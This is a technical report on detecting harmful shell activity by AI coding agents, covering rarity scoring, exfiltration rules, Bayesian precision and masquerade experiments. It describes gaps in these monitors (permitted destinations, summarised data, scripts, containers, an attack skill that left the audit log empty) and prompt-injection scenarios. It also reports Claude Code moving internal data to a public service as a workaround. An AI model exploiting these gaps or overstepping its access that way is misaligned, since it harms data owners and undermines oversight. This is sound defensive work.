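The obvious estimate of p is the command's share of past commands, but for an unseen command this is zero, and the formula gives an infinite score. Add-one smoothing solves this by pretending that every type of command has run one extra time:

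p = (past uses + 1) / (all past commands + number of command types)

For an agent with 10,000 past commands and a list of 500 command types, including some it has never used, the denominator is 10,500.

| Past uses | Estimated probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,049 | 1,050 / 10,500 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 100 / 10,500 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 4 / 10,500 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 2 / 10,500 | 12.4 |
| 0 | 1 / 10,500 | 13.4 |

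A command that the agent has never run scores only 2 bits higher than one it has run three times, and even this difference is uncertain. If commands occur independently, a legitimate command with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the 10,000 past commands. It would then score the maximum of 13.4 bits, although it is a normal part of the agent's work. For example, agents occasionally have to restore a backup or renew a certificate, and a short history may well include neither.

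New types of command can appear often even when nothing is wrong. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next command is of a new type by dividing the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the number of past commands. If 100 types have occurred once in 10,000 past commands, that chance is about 100 / 10,000, or 1%. An agent that runs 100 shell commands in a session would then run about one command of a new type per session.

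A fixed threshold also changes its meaning as the history grows. Suppose a team flags every command that scores above 12 bits and keeps the same 500 types:

| Past commands | Score of an unseen command | Commands that the rule flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.6 | None |
| 10,000 | 13.4 | Those with no past uses or one |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | Those with up to 23 past uses |

The rule can't flag anything when there are 1,000 past commands, and with 100,000 it flags commands the agent has run many times. A threshold on rank, such as the rarest 0.1% of commands, would be more stable, though it would always flag something.

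When tool calls have a regular structure, a detector can measure how unusual their text is. Mooney's *MCP security risks* describes a Datadog rule that compares the text of a tool's query with past queries in the audit log. The rule works best if the queries follow a fixed form, such as searches for open tickets of a certain severity. Mooney also recommends searching for semicolons and other characters that separate shell commands, because they are uncommon in such queries. These characters are common in ordinary shell commands, so this recommendation doesn't apply to a shell tool.

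### Unusual order and parent processes

Common commands can occur in an unusual order. An agent might often read configuration files and use `curl`, but never one right after the other. A system can detect this by estimating the probability of each command given the one before it and applying the same formula.

Scoring pairs is difficult because there are far more possible pairs than commands. With 500 command types there are 250,000 possible pairs, and a history of 10,000 commands can cover at most 4% of them. Suppose the agent has read a credentials file 30 times. With add-one smoothing, any command type that has never followed such a read has a probability of 1/530 and scores 9.0 bits. An upload that has never followed one of the 30 reads therefore scores the same as a harmless command that hasn't either.

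Grouping the commands helps the detector separate the two cases. If it has only five groups (reading, packaging, sending, testing and everything else) and 20 of the 30 reads were followed by a test, another test has a probability of 21/35 and scores 0.7 bits. Sending, which has never followed such a read, has a probability of 1/35 and scores 5.1 bits, which is lower than its score without grouping.

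*Unsupervised Log Anomaly Detection with Few Unique Tokens* accounts for the order of log entries with a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between a few hidden states that each make some entries more likely than others. The model learns the probabilities of these moves and entries from past logs, and an entry is anomalous if it makes the whole sequence much less likely. The hidden states group the commands, so nobody has to do it by hand.

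The parent process, the one that started a program, also gives context. For conventional software, an unexpected parent can be strong evidence, such as when a database server starts a shell. But coding agents start shells routinely. In a session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, an agent started five shells within 10 seconds, one for each step, and the kernel recorded 64 program launches. The direct parent of an agent's command is therefore often a short-lived shell, and the detector has to follow the chain of parents further up to find the agent.

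Identifying the agent also takes work, because Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run in different ways. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses the same Node.js program as many unrelated applications. Once a detector can identify each agent's processes, it can also flag other processes that access the agent's files. One rule by Hernández and Lo Prete flags any process outside the agent's process tree that reads or writes the agent's configuration folder, which contains its access tokens.

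A process's ancestry can also change how urgently a team treats other evidence. Elastic (2026) has a rule that gives the highest severity, "critical", to certain existing security alerts if the process or its direct parent is an AI coding tool. The rule fires only after another alert, so the parent itself isn't the anomaly.

### Exfiltration patterns in one command

Unlike a rarity score, which doesn't depend on what a command does, an exfiltration signature describes a specific kind of transfer. The simplest signatures match a single command. One is Haag's *Linux Curl Upload File*, published for Splunk, a system for searching logs. It matches a `curl` command that has certain options, most of which are for sending data, and names either of the two files where Amazon's command-line tool keeps its credentials and settings.

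The rule matches on the program's name and the full command line. It also lists the time, machine, user and parent process, which help an analyst investigate. It doesn't use the network destination, because the `dest` field identifies the machine where the command ran.

The rule has a risk score of 64, its impact of 80 multiplied by its confidence of 80%. The rule's author sets both numbers, so the score is a judgement, not a measured probability that the command is harmful.

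Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration Through Curl* (2025) is much broader. It covers uploads of any file to a web address and has a lower risk score of 47. Its query, last updated in July 2026, contains a long list of exceptions, some for particular scripts in particular folders. Elastic presumably added these after legitimate uploads triggered the rule. Haag's narrow rule needs fewer exceptions but doesn't cover other sensitive files. Haag suggests either adding more files to it or starting with all uploads of one type and filtering from there.

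Datadog's rule *Cloud credentials accessed by network utility* detects access to credentials, before any transfer out of the system. Cloud machines can request temporary credentials from a local service, and the rule fires when someone uses a program such as `curl` to do this in an interactive session. It needs the program's name, the address it requested and the type of session. The interactive condition suits human intruders, but the rule would not fire if an agent's harness ran commands without an interactive session, as it may do.

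### Exfiltration patterns across several commands

Rules that check one command at a time miss attacks in which each command looks routine. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains models to screen agents' actions, includes a test with four requests that each resemble part of a security audit but together collect credentials and send them to an outsider. No single step is clearly malicious, so a detector has to consider the whole sequence.

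An agent can also leak data without an attacker. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, describes how Claude Code moved internal data to a public system as a workaround while trying to finish a task. It used only familiar steps, such as reading files, retrying and sharing through a common developer service. Rubrik's existing tools logged the sequence but did not block it.

A full sequence rule covers a read of sensitive data, then packaging or encoding, then a transfer to a new destination. The detector keeps a short history for each session and opens a possible match at the sensitive read. After the packaging or encoding step, a connection to a destination outside the baseline completes the match. If the time window ends first, the detector discards the partial match.

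Published rules often cover only part of an exfiltration sequence. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* matches when a process running under an AI tool encodes or compresses data and the same process connects to an outside address within 30 seconds. It doesn't require a read of sensitive data or a new destination. Because the query links the two events by process identifier, it can match a Python script that encodes a file and sends it, but a pipeline of separate programs needs a rule that links events by session or common ancestor.

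A separate Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), partly covers the missing first stage by flagging AI tools that access credentials, browser passwords or shell settings. But on Linux, as of September 2026, it detects only the creation of such files, because Elastic has not yet implemented events for reading them.

DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* describes a rule that applies even earlier, before the agent reads anything. The agent NanoClaw runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the rule detects a three-step process that gives the container access to folders on the host machine. DTEX doesn't publish the exact query, but its related rules use process parameters (the arguments of each program) and parent processes. An analyst still has to determine what the folders contained and what the agent read.

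| Rule | Type | Stage it covers | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | One command | Transfer that names a credentials file | Program name, full command line |
| Datadog | One command | Access to cloud credentials | Program name, requested address, session type |
| Elastic, encoding rule | Two events within 30 seconds | Packaging, then an outside connection | Program, arguments, parent, process identifier, destination address |
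| DTEX | Three steps | Preparing access to host folders | Probably process parameters and parent process |

The length of the window strongly affects both kinds of error. Agents in the data from Zhu and colleagues averaged about one tool call every 24 seconds. At that rate, a 30-second window would usually be too short for three separate calls, although it could cover a single script or an agent as fast as the one Hernández and Lo Prete recorded.

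A longer window between a sensitive read and an upload produces more chance matches. Suppose an agent reads a sensitive file twice and makes ten legitimate uploads at random times during an eight-hour day. With a 30-second window, an upload follows a sensitive read by chance about once in 48 working days. With a one-hour window, this happens about 1.4 times a day. Requiring the upload to go to a new destination would remove most of these matches, as long as the agent normally uploads to the same few places.

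It is better to link events by evidence that they belong together than by closeness in time. Sysdig's field list includes a session identifier that appears in both the harness events and the system events, so a rule can connect a logged tool call to the processes and file reads in the same session. Elastic used a similar approach in a July 2026 case on a developer's Mac. Its analysts started from a suspicious domain contacted by a process under the coding agent, along with related alerts on the same machine, and reconstructed one sequence from many noisy events.

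Sequence rules can also include the baseline measures. In Ben Naim's hypothetical scenario, the support agent reads a ticket containing an attacker's hidden instruction. It queries a customer table for the first time and gets 2,400 rows. It then sends an email without first writing a ticket response, which is an unusual order, and the email is 28 kilobytes instead of the usual 200 to 800 bytes. Any one of these deviations could be a false alarm, so Ben Naim reserves the highest alert for three or more by the same agent in a short time. Mooney likewise recommends combining a sudden increase in tool calls with unusual queries.

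### Legitimate work with the same pattern

Some ordinary tasks go through all three stages of an exfiltration sequence:

| Task | How it resembles exfiltration | Evidence that can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Reads whole folders, possibly including keys, compresses them and sends them elsewhere | A fixed schedule, a known script and the usual destination |
| Deployment | Reads a cloud credential, packages an application and sends it to a server | A planned release at that time |
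| Package publishing | Reads an access token, builds an archive and uploads it to a public registry | A request to publish, and an archive that contains only project files |
| Bug report | Collects logs, which can contain passwords, and sends them to a supplier | An open support case and approval from the user |

Elastic's notes on its `curl` rule list backups, data synchronisation, scheduled uploads and developer testing as causes of false positives. Splunk's *Windows Curl Upload to Remote Destination* lists source-control applications, which developers use to store and share code, as another cause. All of these are routine in software development, so a coding agent is likely to trigger such rules more often than an office worker would.

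The usual remedy is an exception for a known script or destination. But an exception for a script is safe only while the script is unchanged, and an exception for a destination covers everything the agent sends there. A narrower exception would combine several fields, such as the script's hash, its schedule and the destination.

Deployments can change the baseline too. In one of Ben Naim's examples, the support agent begins to read a new table two days after engineers renamed the old one. The detector correctly flags the table as new, but the change is harmless, so the team should log it without paging anyone. To recognise such cases, the detector or an analyst needs a record of deployments to check.

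Bug reports are perhaps the hardest case, because they are irregular and often go to a new destination. Attackers can also disguise data theft as a bug report, and the command can be identical to the one used for a real report. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives uploading logs for troubleshooting as a typical disguise in its data-theft tasks.

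This uncertainty may be why Splunk labels four of the five searches in *Suspicious MCP Activities* as "Hunting", its term for searches that analysts use to look for leads rather than to trigger alerts. The searches concern agents' use of files, databases and GitHub.

### Transfers that these rules miss

Rules that flag new destinations miss transfers to permitted ones. Many organisations permit code hosts, cloud storage and email services, where outsiders also have accounts. The domain in the audit record can be the same whether the data goes to the organisation's own account or an outsider's. Recording the account, repository or email recipient would help to distinguish them, but a network log of domains doesn't include these details.

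Content-based rules in data loss prevention tools search outgoing traffic for recognisable formats, such as sixteen-digit card numbers, so they miss information that an agent has summarised or restructured. Ben Naim instead looks at what the agent read beforehand and how much it sent. This works for the 28-kilobyte email in the scenario, but the size would not help if the summary were only a few sentences long.

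A rule that reads only the logged command can miss a transfer made inside a script such as `sync_cache.sh`. A log of child processes shows the other programs that the script starts. If the script makes the connection itself, there may be no separate transfer program to log, so the detector needs records of network connections and file reads. Containers can also hide activity. DTEX's collector can't observe what happens inside a container, but it can record the host programs that manage it.

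Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe a demonstration attack that left the harness's audit log empty. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga published a skill, presented as a testing tool, in a large public catalogue. When a developer installed and activated it, it sent the project's entire code to an outside server. The attack took four interactions with the user. Li et al. argue that logging more of the agent's actions would not be enough, because the agent did what the user asked and no single action was anomalous. They think a detector also needs a statement of which files and network destinations each skill should use, and skills don't currently come with one.

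## What probability theory says about combining and thresholding signals

Precision depends on the base rate as well as a signal's error rates. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship and also helps with combining signals and choosing a threshold.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (one minus the false-negative rate) and f the false-positive rate. A share b × d of all events is then harmful and flagged, while a share (1 − b) × f is legitimate but flagged. Precision is therefore:

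precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical company's agents run 1,000,000 commands a day, 10 of them harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful commands and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate commands | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 99.9% of all commands, but only 9 of its 1,009 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%.

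Even if the detector found all 10 harmful commands, precision would rise to only 1.0%. To reach 50% precision while finding 9 of the 10, it could raise only 9 false flags a day. This is a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than 0.1%.

The theorem is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after a flag = odds before × (d / f)

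The factor d / f is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the signal is to flag a harmful event than a legitimate one. Here it is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Even a signal this strong raises the odds that a flagged event is harmful only from 1:99,999 to about 1:111.

### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson applied this calculation to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring the base rate when judging such probabilities. In his medical example, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

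For the security case, Axelsson assumed a small site with a few dozen computers and users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and affect ten records each, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000 records. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
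| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

To count alarms, Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then means 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One person might be able to check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that person to stop taking them seriously. He concluded that a detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions.

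Axelsson found no computer security experiments on the officer's reaction to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

Axelsson also compared his required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. The anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. Some other detectors, based on known attacks or sequences of system calls, came close, but he doubted that their results would hold elsewhere. One major test used simulated network traffic, and he suspected that its harmless traffic had varied too little to cause many false alarms.

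NIDES was an intrusion detector from SRI International, where Denning had developed her model. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Debra Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) reports that the detector caught simulated programs posing as other programs in 101 of 130 cases, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. If these rates applied to the commands in the fleet example, the company would get about 13,000 false flags and 8 true ones a day.

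The base rate is the least well-supported number in these calculations. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the figure of 10 harmful commands in the fleet example is invented. If a hijacked agent ran 1,000 harmful commands in a day, the same detector would have a precision of 47%. But its 900 correct flags would all concern one incident, so precision also depends on what a team counts as an event.

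### Commands, sessions and days

Suppose the company divides its 1,000,000 daily commands into 10,000 sessions of 100. If the ten harmful commands fall in ten different sessions, 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, which is 100 times the base rate for individual commands. A detector that flagged 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of legitimate ones would raise 9 true flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 47%.

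Keeping the same error rates for whole sessions is hard, though. The simplest method flags a session whenever the detector flags any command in it. If false flags occur independently, a legitimate session has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one. The method would then flag about 951 legitimate sessions and 9 harmful ones, for a precision of 0.95%, almost the same as for single commands.

Precision is higher if false flags cluster within sessions. If the 1,000 false flags came from 100 sessions, precision would be 9 in 109, or 8%. Some clustering is likely because an agent that starts using an unfamiliar program often uses it repeatedly, as in the citation run with 32 uses of `curl`.

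A detector can also score a whole block of commands at once, which lets it use information that a single command doesn't contain, such as the order of the commands. *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities* (DuMouchel, 1999) tested whether the order of commands in blocks of 100 fitted a user's past behaviour. The test detected about 78% of the blocks from simulated intrusions, with a false-positive rate of about 6.6%. At 10,000 blocks a day, that rate would give about 660 false flags. The simulated intrusions were data from other users, so a block with a single harmful command would probably be harder to detect.

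False-positive rates can also be measured per day. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, define the rate as either the share of a normal user's audit records that exceed the threshold or the chance that NIDES declares a normal user anomalous at some point during the day. Users of SRI's own Unix systems averaged about 2,000 records a day. If each record had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a normal user would have an 86% chance of at least one false flag each day.

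The actual chance would be lower because NIDES scores were not independent. Each score described recent activity as a whole, so high scores tended to follow one another. NIDES notified the security officer only when the alert level changed, to avoid repeating the same warning. Javitz and Valdes note that the daily false-positive rate, multiplied by the number of users, roughly reflects the work spent on false leads.

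### Ways to combine signals

A single weak signal can't overcome such a low base rate, so detectors often combine several. The rates in this example are invented:

| Signal | Share of harmful commands | Share of legitimate commands | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-hours | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Burst | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| New destination | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |

Here are the results of four methods for commands with different signals. The likelihood ratios assume that the signals are independent and count the absence of a signal as evidence.

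| Signals present | Highest severity | Sum with equal weights | T² | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-hours only | Low | 1 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Off-hours and burst | Medium | 2 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| New destination only | High | 1 | 1.80 | 19 |
| All three | High | 3 | 2.94 | 112.5 |

Taking the highest severity is easy to explain, and a weak signal can't dilute a strong one. But this method ignores every signal except the strongest, so a command with all three signals gets the same result as one with only a new destination, although its likelihood ratio is almost six times as high.

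A weighted sum combines evidence from several signals, but its ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights it counts the signals, similar to Ben Naim's rule of reserving the highest alert for three or more deviations. In this example, that sum ranks a command with off-hours and burst signals above one with only a new destination, while the likelihood ratios reverse the order by a wide margin.

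NIDES used a statistic called T². For each measure, such as the files a user accessed, it calculated how much recent activity differed from the user's long-term profile. It then looked up how often a difference at least that large had occurred in the past and converted this probability to a score, S, on a common scale. In examples from Debra Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995), in *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, a difference at its 80th percentile gives an S of 1.28, and one at its 90th percentile gives 1.65. T² is the mean of the squared scores:

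T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / n

The common scale lets NIDES combine measures as different as processor time and file names. Squaring gives extreme values more influence, but averaging can still make a very rare event on one measure look only mildly unusual overall. NIDES limited S to 4 for its activity-volume measures, and ordinary activity should exceed that value only about 6 times in 100,000. If one of 20 independent measures is at 4 and the squares of the others average 1, T² is 1.75, which ordinary activity would exceed about 2% of the time.

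T² also depends only on how rare each signal is in normal activity. In the table, each signal present contributes the S value for its share of legitimate commands, and an absent signal contributes zero. The T² values would be the same even if harmful commands never went to new destinations.

Likelihood ratios do use the rates for harmful commands. If the signals are independent, the ratios for a command with all three multiply to 1.25 × 3 × 30 = 112.5. The combined ratio raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 0.11%. In the fleet example, about 800 legitimate commands and an average of 0.9 harmful ones would have all three signals each day. Multiplying the ratios is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the signals in which each weight is the logarithm of that signal's ratio.

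The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for any permitted false-positive rate, flagging events in descending order of likelihood ratio detects the largest share of harmful events. If the company permits a rate of 0.2%, the best rule based on these three signals flags commands that combine a burst with a new destination, whatever the hour. This rule detects 18% of harmful commands.

Javitz and Valdes knew the lemma but chose not to use it, because it requires the probability of each event during an intrusion. They had too few recorded intrusions to estimate those probabilities, didn't think other users' normal work was a good substitute, and expected future attacks to differ from past ones. DuMouchel's test compares a user's behaviour with an explicit alternative, but its accuracy depends partly on how well that alternative describes real intruders.

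Without a comparison group, such as intruders, a detector can mistake rarity for evidence of harm. In an example from Javitz and Valdes, an event makes up 0.01% of a user's activity but only 0.0001% of the comparison group's. A rarity score would mark the event as suspicious, although it is 100 times as common in the user's activity as in the group's.

### When signals occur together

The figure of 112.5 holds only if the signals are independent within both harmful and legitimate activity. They often aren't, because one legitimate cause can produce all three. For example, a new backup job may run at night, start many commands and upload files to a new server.

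If the signals were independent, 0.08% of legitimate commands would have all three. Jobs like this backup could raise that share to 0.8% without changing how often each signal occurs on its own. If 9% of harmful commands still have all three, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.09 / 0.008 = 11.25, and the probability of harm is about 0.011%. Multiplying the signals' separate likelihood ratios would overstate the odds of harm by a factor of ten.

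Signals can also occur together in harmful activity, which raises the ratio again. But in the example, only 30% of harmful commands are part of a burst. Even if all of those also ran off-hours and went to a new destination, the ratio would be 0.3 / 0.008 = 37.5, well below 112.5.

In the extreme case, two rules detect the same thing. An upload to a new server may trigger one rule for new domains and another for new network addresses. If each rule has a ratio of 30, multiplying the ratios gives 900, even though the second flag adds no information.

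A team can use its logs to count how often signals coincide in legitimate work, but it usually has too few harmful commands to measure how often they coincide in those. NIDES partly dealt with this problem by setting its thresholds from past values of T² itself. This accounts for the correlations in normal activity, so they don't raise the false-positive rate above the intended level.

T² still can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Javitz and Valdes describe a user who opens a certain file every day, but only in the hour after lunch. If someone uses the account to open it between 9 and 10 a.m., both the file and the hour are normal for that user, so NIDES would not find the event anomalous. Its predecessor, *IDES*, did take correlations between measures into account (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988). Javitz and Valdes considered the limited use of combinations one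 of the main weaknesses of NIDES, but they worried there would be too many combinations to learn. A user with 100 commands and 1,000 files already has 100,000 possible pairs.

### A composite score for agents

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common framework for scoring the behaviour of AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and its first version, from April 2026, expires on 17 October 2026 unless Sharif updates it.

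Each event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means behaviour is identical to the baseline, and a score of 1 matches the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. The score is a weighted combination of four components: the rate of events, the mix of event categories, the likelihood of the chosen tool, and agreement with the baseline of similar agents.

Sharif leaves the weights to the implementer, who must disclose them to the recipients of the alerts. The draft also contains no formulas for the components and no alert threshold. These choices can decide whether an event is flagged. If the components are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 in the order above, equal weights give a score of 0.33. With 70% of the weight on the tool and 10% on each of the others, the score is 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the event only with the second set of weights.

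The score is not a probability of harm, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm. Scores for different agents are also hard to compare, because each scale depends on the largest deviation in that agent's baseline. The same change could score close to 1 for an agent whose past behavior was steady and much lower for one whose past behavior was erratic. An implementation must compare each event with both a short-term and a long-term baseline (Sharif recommends 24 hours and 90 days), but the draft doesn't explain how to combine the two results.

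Sharif's example is a shopping agent that makes 95% of its payments through one service, Stripe. An attacker's instruction makes it send repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through another service. Sharif gives the choice of service a high component score because the agent uses that service for at most 5% of payments. But the agent normally produces 8 events a minute, 40% of them payments, so it would legitimately use a service other than Stripe about once every six minutes. The alert must therefore depend mostly on the new recipient, the sudden increase in events and the shift towards payments. Sharif concludes that the combined score exceeds the alert threshold but gives no value for either.

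### Setting a threshold from costs

If a team knows the probability that an event is harmful, it can set a threshold by comparing costs. A review is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

probability of harm × loss prevented > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $10 and missing a harmful command costs $50,000. If a review always prevents the loss, the team should review any command with a probability of harm above 10 / 50,000, or 0.02%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 20. A command whose only signal is a new destination has a ratio of 19, just below the threshold, while a command with all three signals is well above it.

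By this measure, low precision can be acceptable. Reviewing the 1,009 daily flags in the fleet example would cost about $10,000 and prevent losses of $450,000. But the reviews would take 84 hours of work a day, which would occupy more than ten people full time.

With fewer reviewers, the practical threshold depends on how many alerts they can check, and the team should start with the events that have the highest expected loss. Javitz and Valdes took a similar view of NIDES, where the officer chose alert levels partly by how many false leads he or she could pursue. In one of their examples, the officer receives only alerts at levels that average three false alarms a day. For the fleet, three a day would mean a false-positive rate of about 3 in a million.

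The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | About 20 |
| The loss is $500,000 | About 2 |
| A review prevents only a tenth of the loss | About 200 |
| Only 1 command in 1,000,000 is harmful | About 200 |

A review may prevent only part of the loss because stolen data has already left the system by the time the reviewer reads the alert. Reviewers may also pay less attention when almost every alert is false, as Axelsson feared, and each review then prevents less loss on average.

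These costs apply to alerts, but the threshold can be much lower for flags that nobody reads until an investigation. Setting either threshold requires realistic probabilities. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, points out that choosing the best threshold requires knowing how the measured features are distributed in normal operation and during an attack.

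### The limit on any combination

Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, model computer activity as a mixture of two random processes, one normal and one harmful. They prove that the accuracy of any detector, even one with perfect knowledge of both distributions, has an upper bound that depends on how much the probabilities of the same events differ between the two processes.

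If harmful and normal activity produce exactly the same records, every likelihood ratio is 1. A detector then flags the same share of both, and its precision equals the base rate. The malicious Git remote in the test by Bühler and colleagues was close to this case, because developers routinely make the same kind of change.

If the three invented signals are independent, the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is about 60 percentage points. Flagging every command with a burst or a new destination achieves this gap, detecting 72% of harmful commands and flagging 11.8% of legitimate ones. The detector in the fleet example has a gap of 89.9 points, so no weighting of these three signals could match it.

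Helman and Liepins add that real detectors can fall far short of the bound, though they generally improve with more past data. Axelsson reports that one detector in their experiments was supposedly close to optimal, but its false-positive rate was at least ten times higher than he required. If it was close to optimal, a better formula would not have helped much, and the detector needed data that separated the two kinds of activity more clearly.

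For an agent, that could mean recording the account that receives an upload or the request that led to a command. Helman and Liepins show that choosing the best set of such attributes is NP-hard even under simple criteria, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore recommend approximate methods, which favour attributes whose values differ between normal and harmful activity and occur often enough in past data to estimate their probabilities.

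## Experiments on shell commands from people and servers

The error rates in such calculations have to come from tests. Before agents were common, researchers tested command detectors on the activity of people and servers. The results vary widely, partly because the tests differ in what counts as one case, how many cases are harmful and how the researchers identified the harmful ones.

### One user's commands in another user's account

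*Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) tested whether commands alone can reveal a masquerader, someone who uses another person's account. The study recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. Fifty users served as targets, and the other 20 supplied the intrusions.

The researchers divided each target's commands into 150 blocks of 100 and used the first 50 blocks as the baseline. After those blocks, a masquerade had a 1% chance of starting at each block and an 80% chance of continuing into the next. Every command in a masquerade block came from one of the 20 other users. This produced 40 masquerades, which made up 4.74% of the data. The labels were reliable because a colleague had inserted the masquerades, and the people running the detectors didn't know where they were.

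The team compared six methods, each of which scored one block at a time:

| Method | What it measures | False-positive rate | Masquerade blocks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new to the user and rare among other users | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Whether each command usually follows the one before it | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences, or plain frequencies if many commands are unfamiliar | 3.2% | 49.3% |
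| Compression | How much space the block adds when compressed together with past commands | 5.0% | 34.2% |
| Sequence-Match | Similarity to the user's past sequences of ten commands | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is among the four most expected | 2.7% | 41.1% |

None of the first four methods achieved the intended false-positive rate of 1%. With thresholds adjusted afterwards, the best methods detected about 30% of masquerade blocks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 70% at 5%. Between those two rates, the simple Uniqueness method did best. About 58% of the flags it raised at its original threshold would be correct at the test's base rate, but only about 3% would be correct if 1 block in 1,000 were harmful.

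Detection was also slow, which matters because an agent can upload a file of keys with a single command. With false positives held at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of masquerades after one block, and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands.

One masquerade shows why the methods disagreed. For several blocks, an intruder in one account repeatedly ran the programs `sed`, `ln` and `sh` in the same order. The account's owner had used all three, but had never run `ln` right after `sed` or `sh` right after `ln`. Methods based on order gave these blocks high scores, but Uniqueness and Compression gave them low scores because the commands were familiar and repetitive.

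Schonlau and colleagues also found a problem with updating baselines. To keep an intruder's commands out of the baseline, their methods added new data only if it looked normal. The baseline therefore became more uniform and the thresholds fell, until the methods flagged ordinary variation as an intrusion. This was worst for Compression, which worked better without updates. A learned baseline for an agent could have the same problem if it excludes everything that gets flagged.

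### What the masquerade data leave out

The detectors used only the name of each command and the user who ran it. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't collect arguments, so `curl` looked the same whether it fetched a web page or uploaded a private key. The experiment couldn't test exfiltration signatures that depend on a file or destination. The system logged the time of each command, but the detectors didn't use it, so the results also don't apply to off-hours or burst signals.

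Schonlau and colleagues considered the simulated intrusions a worst case, because a real intruder would probably behave more strangely than an ordinary user doing ordinary work. Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, object that no attacker issued any of the commands, so the test measures whether a detector can identify who issued them. They add that the users had different jobs and levels of Unix skill, which affects how distinctive their commands are.

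The objection matters more for agents. A hijacked agent is still the same model with the same habits, and perhaps only a few of its commands serve the attacker. The experiment replaces 100 commands in a row with someone else's, which is a much larger change and closer to a person taking over an agent's account and typing commands directly.

Later researchers improved detection on the same data by 56%, at a false-positive rate of 1.3%, but the data still had no attackers. Ben Salem and Stolfo instead asked computer science students to act as attackers, giving each 15 minutes at an absent colleague's computer. They told some students to look for information they could use for financial gain, and gave others a harmless reason to use the computer or no particular reason. They hypothesized that a thief who doesn't know the files has to search for valuable ones.

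*Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* reports that a detector based on search behaviour found all the masqueraders in the paper's own simulated data, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, though another version of the abstract gives 0.1%. The method seems less suitable for agents. A coding agent often has to search an unfamiliar project before it can do its work, so a lot of searching would be weaker evidence of theft.

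### Sessions scored by a small language model

By 2023, researchers could work with much larger collections of commands that included arguments. For *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, Zefang Liu and John Buford of JPMorgan Chase used 90 days of keystroke logs from over 15,000 users of production systems. After extracting the commands and removing duplicates, they had 1.15 million sessions, which they scored as whole sessions rather than command by command.

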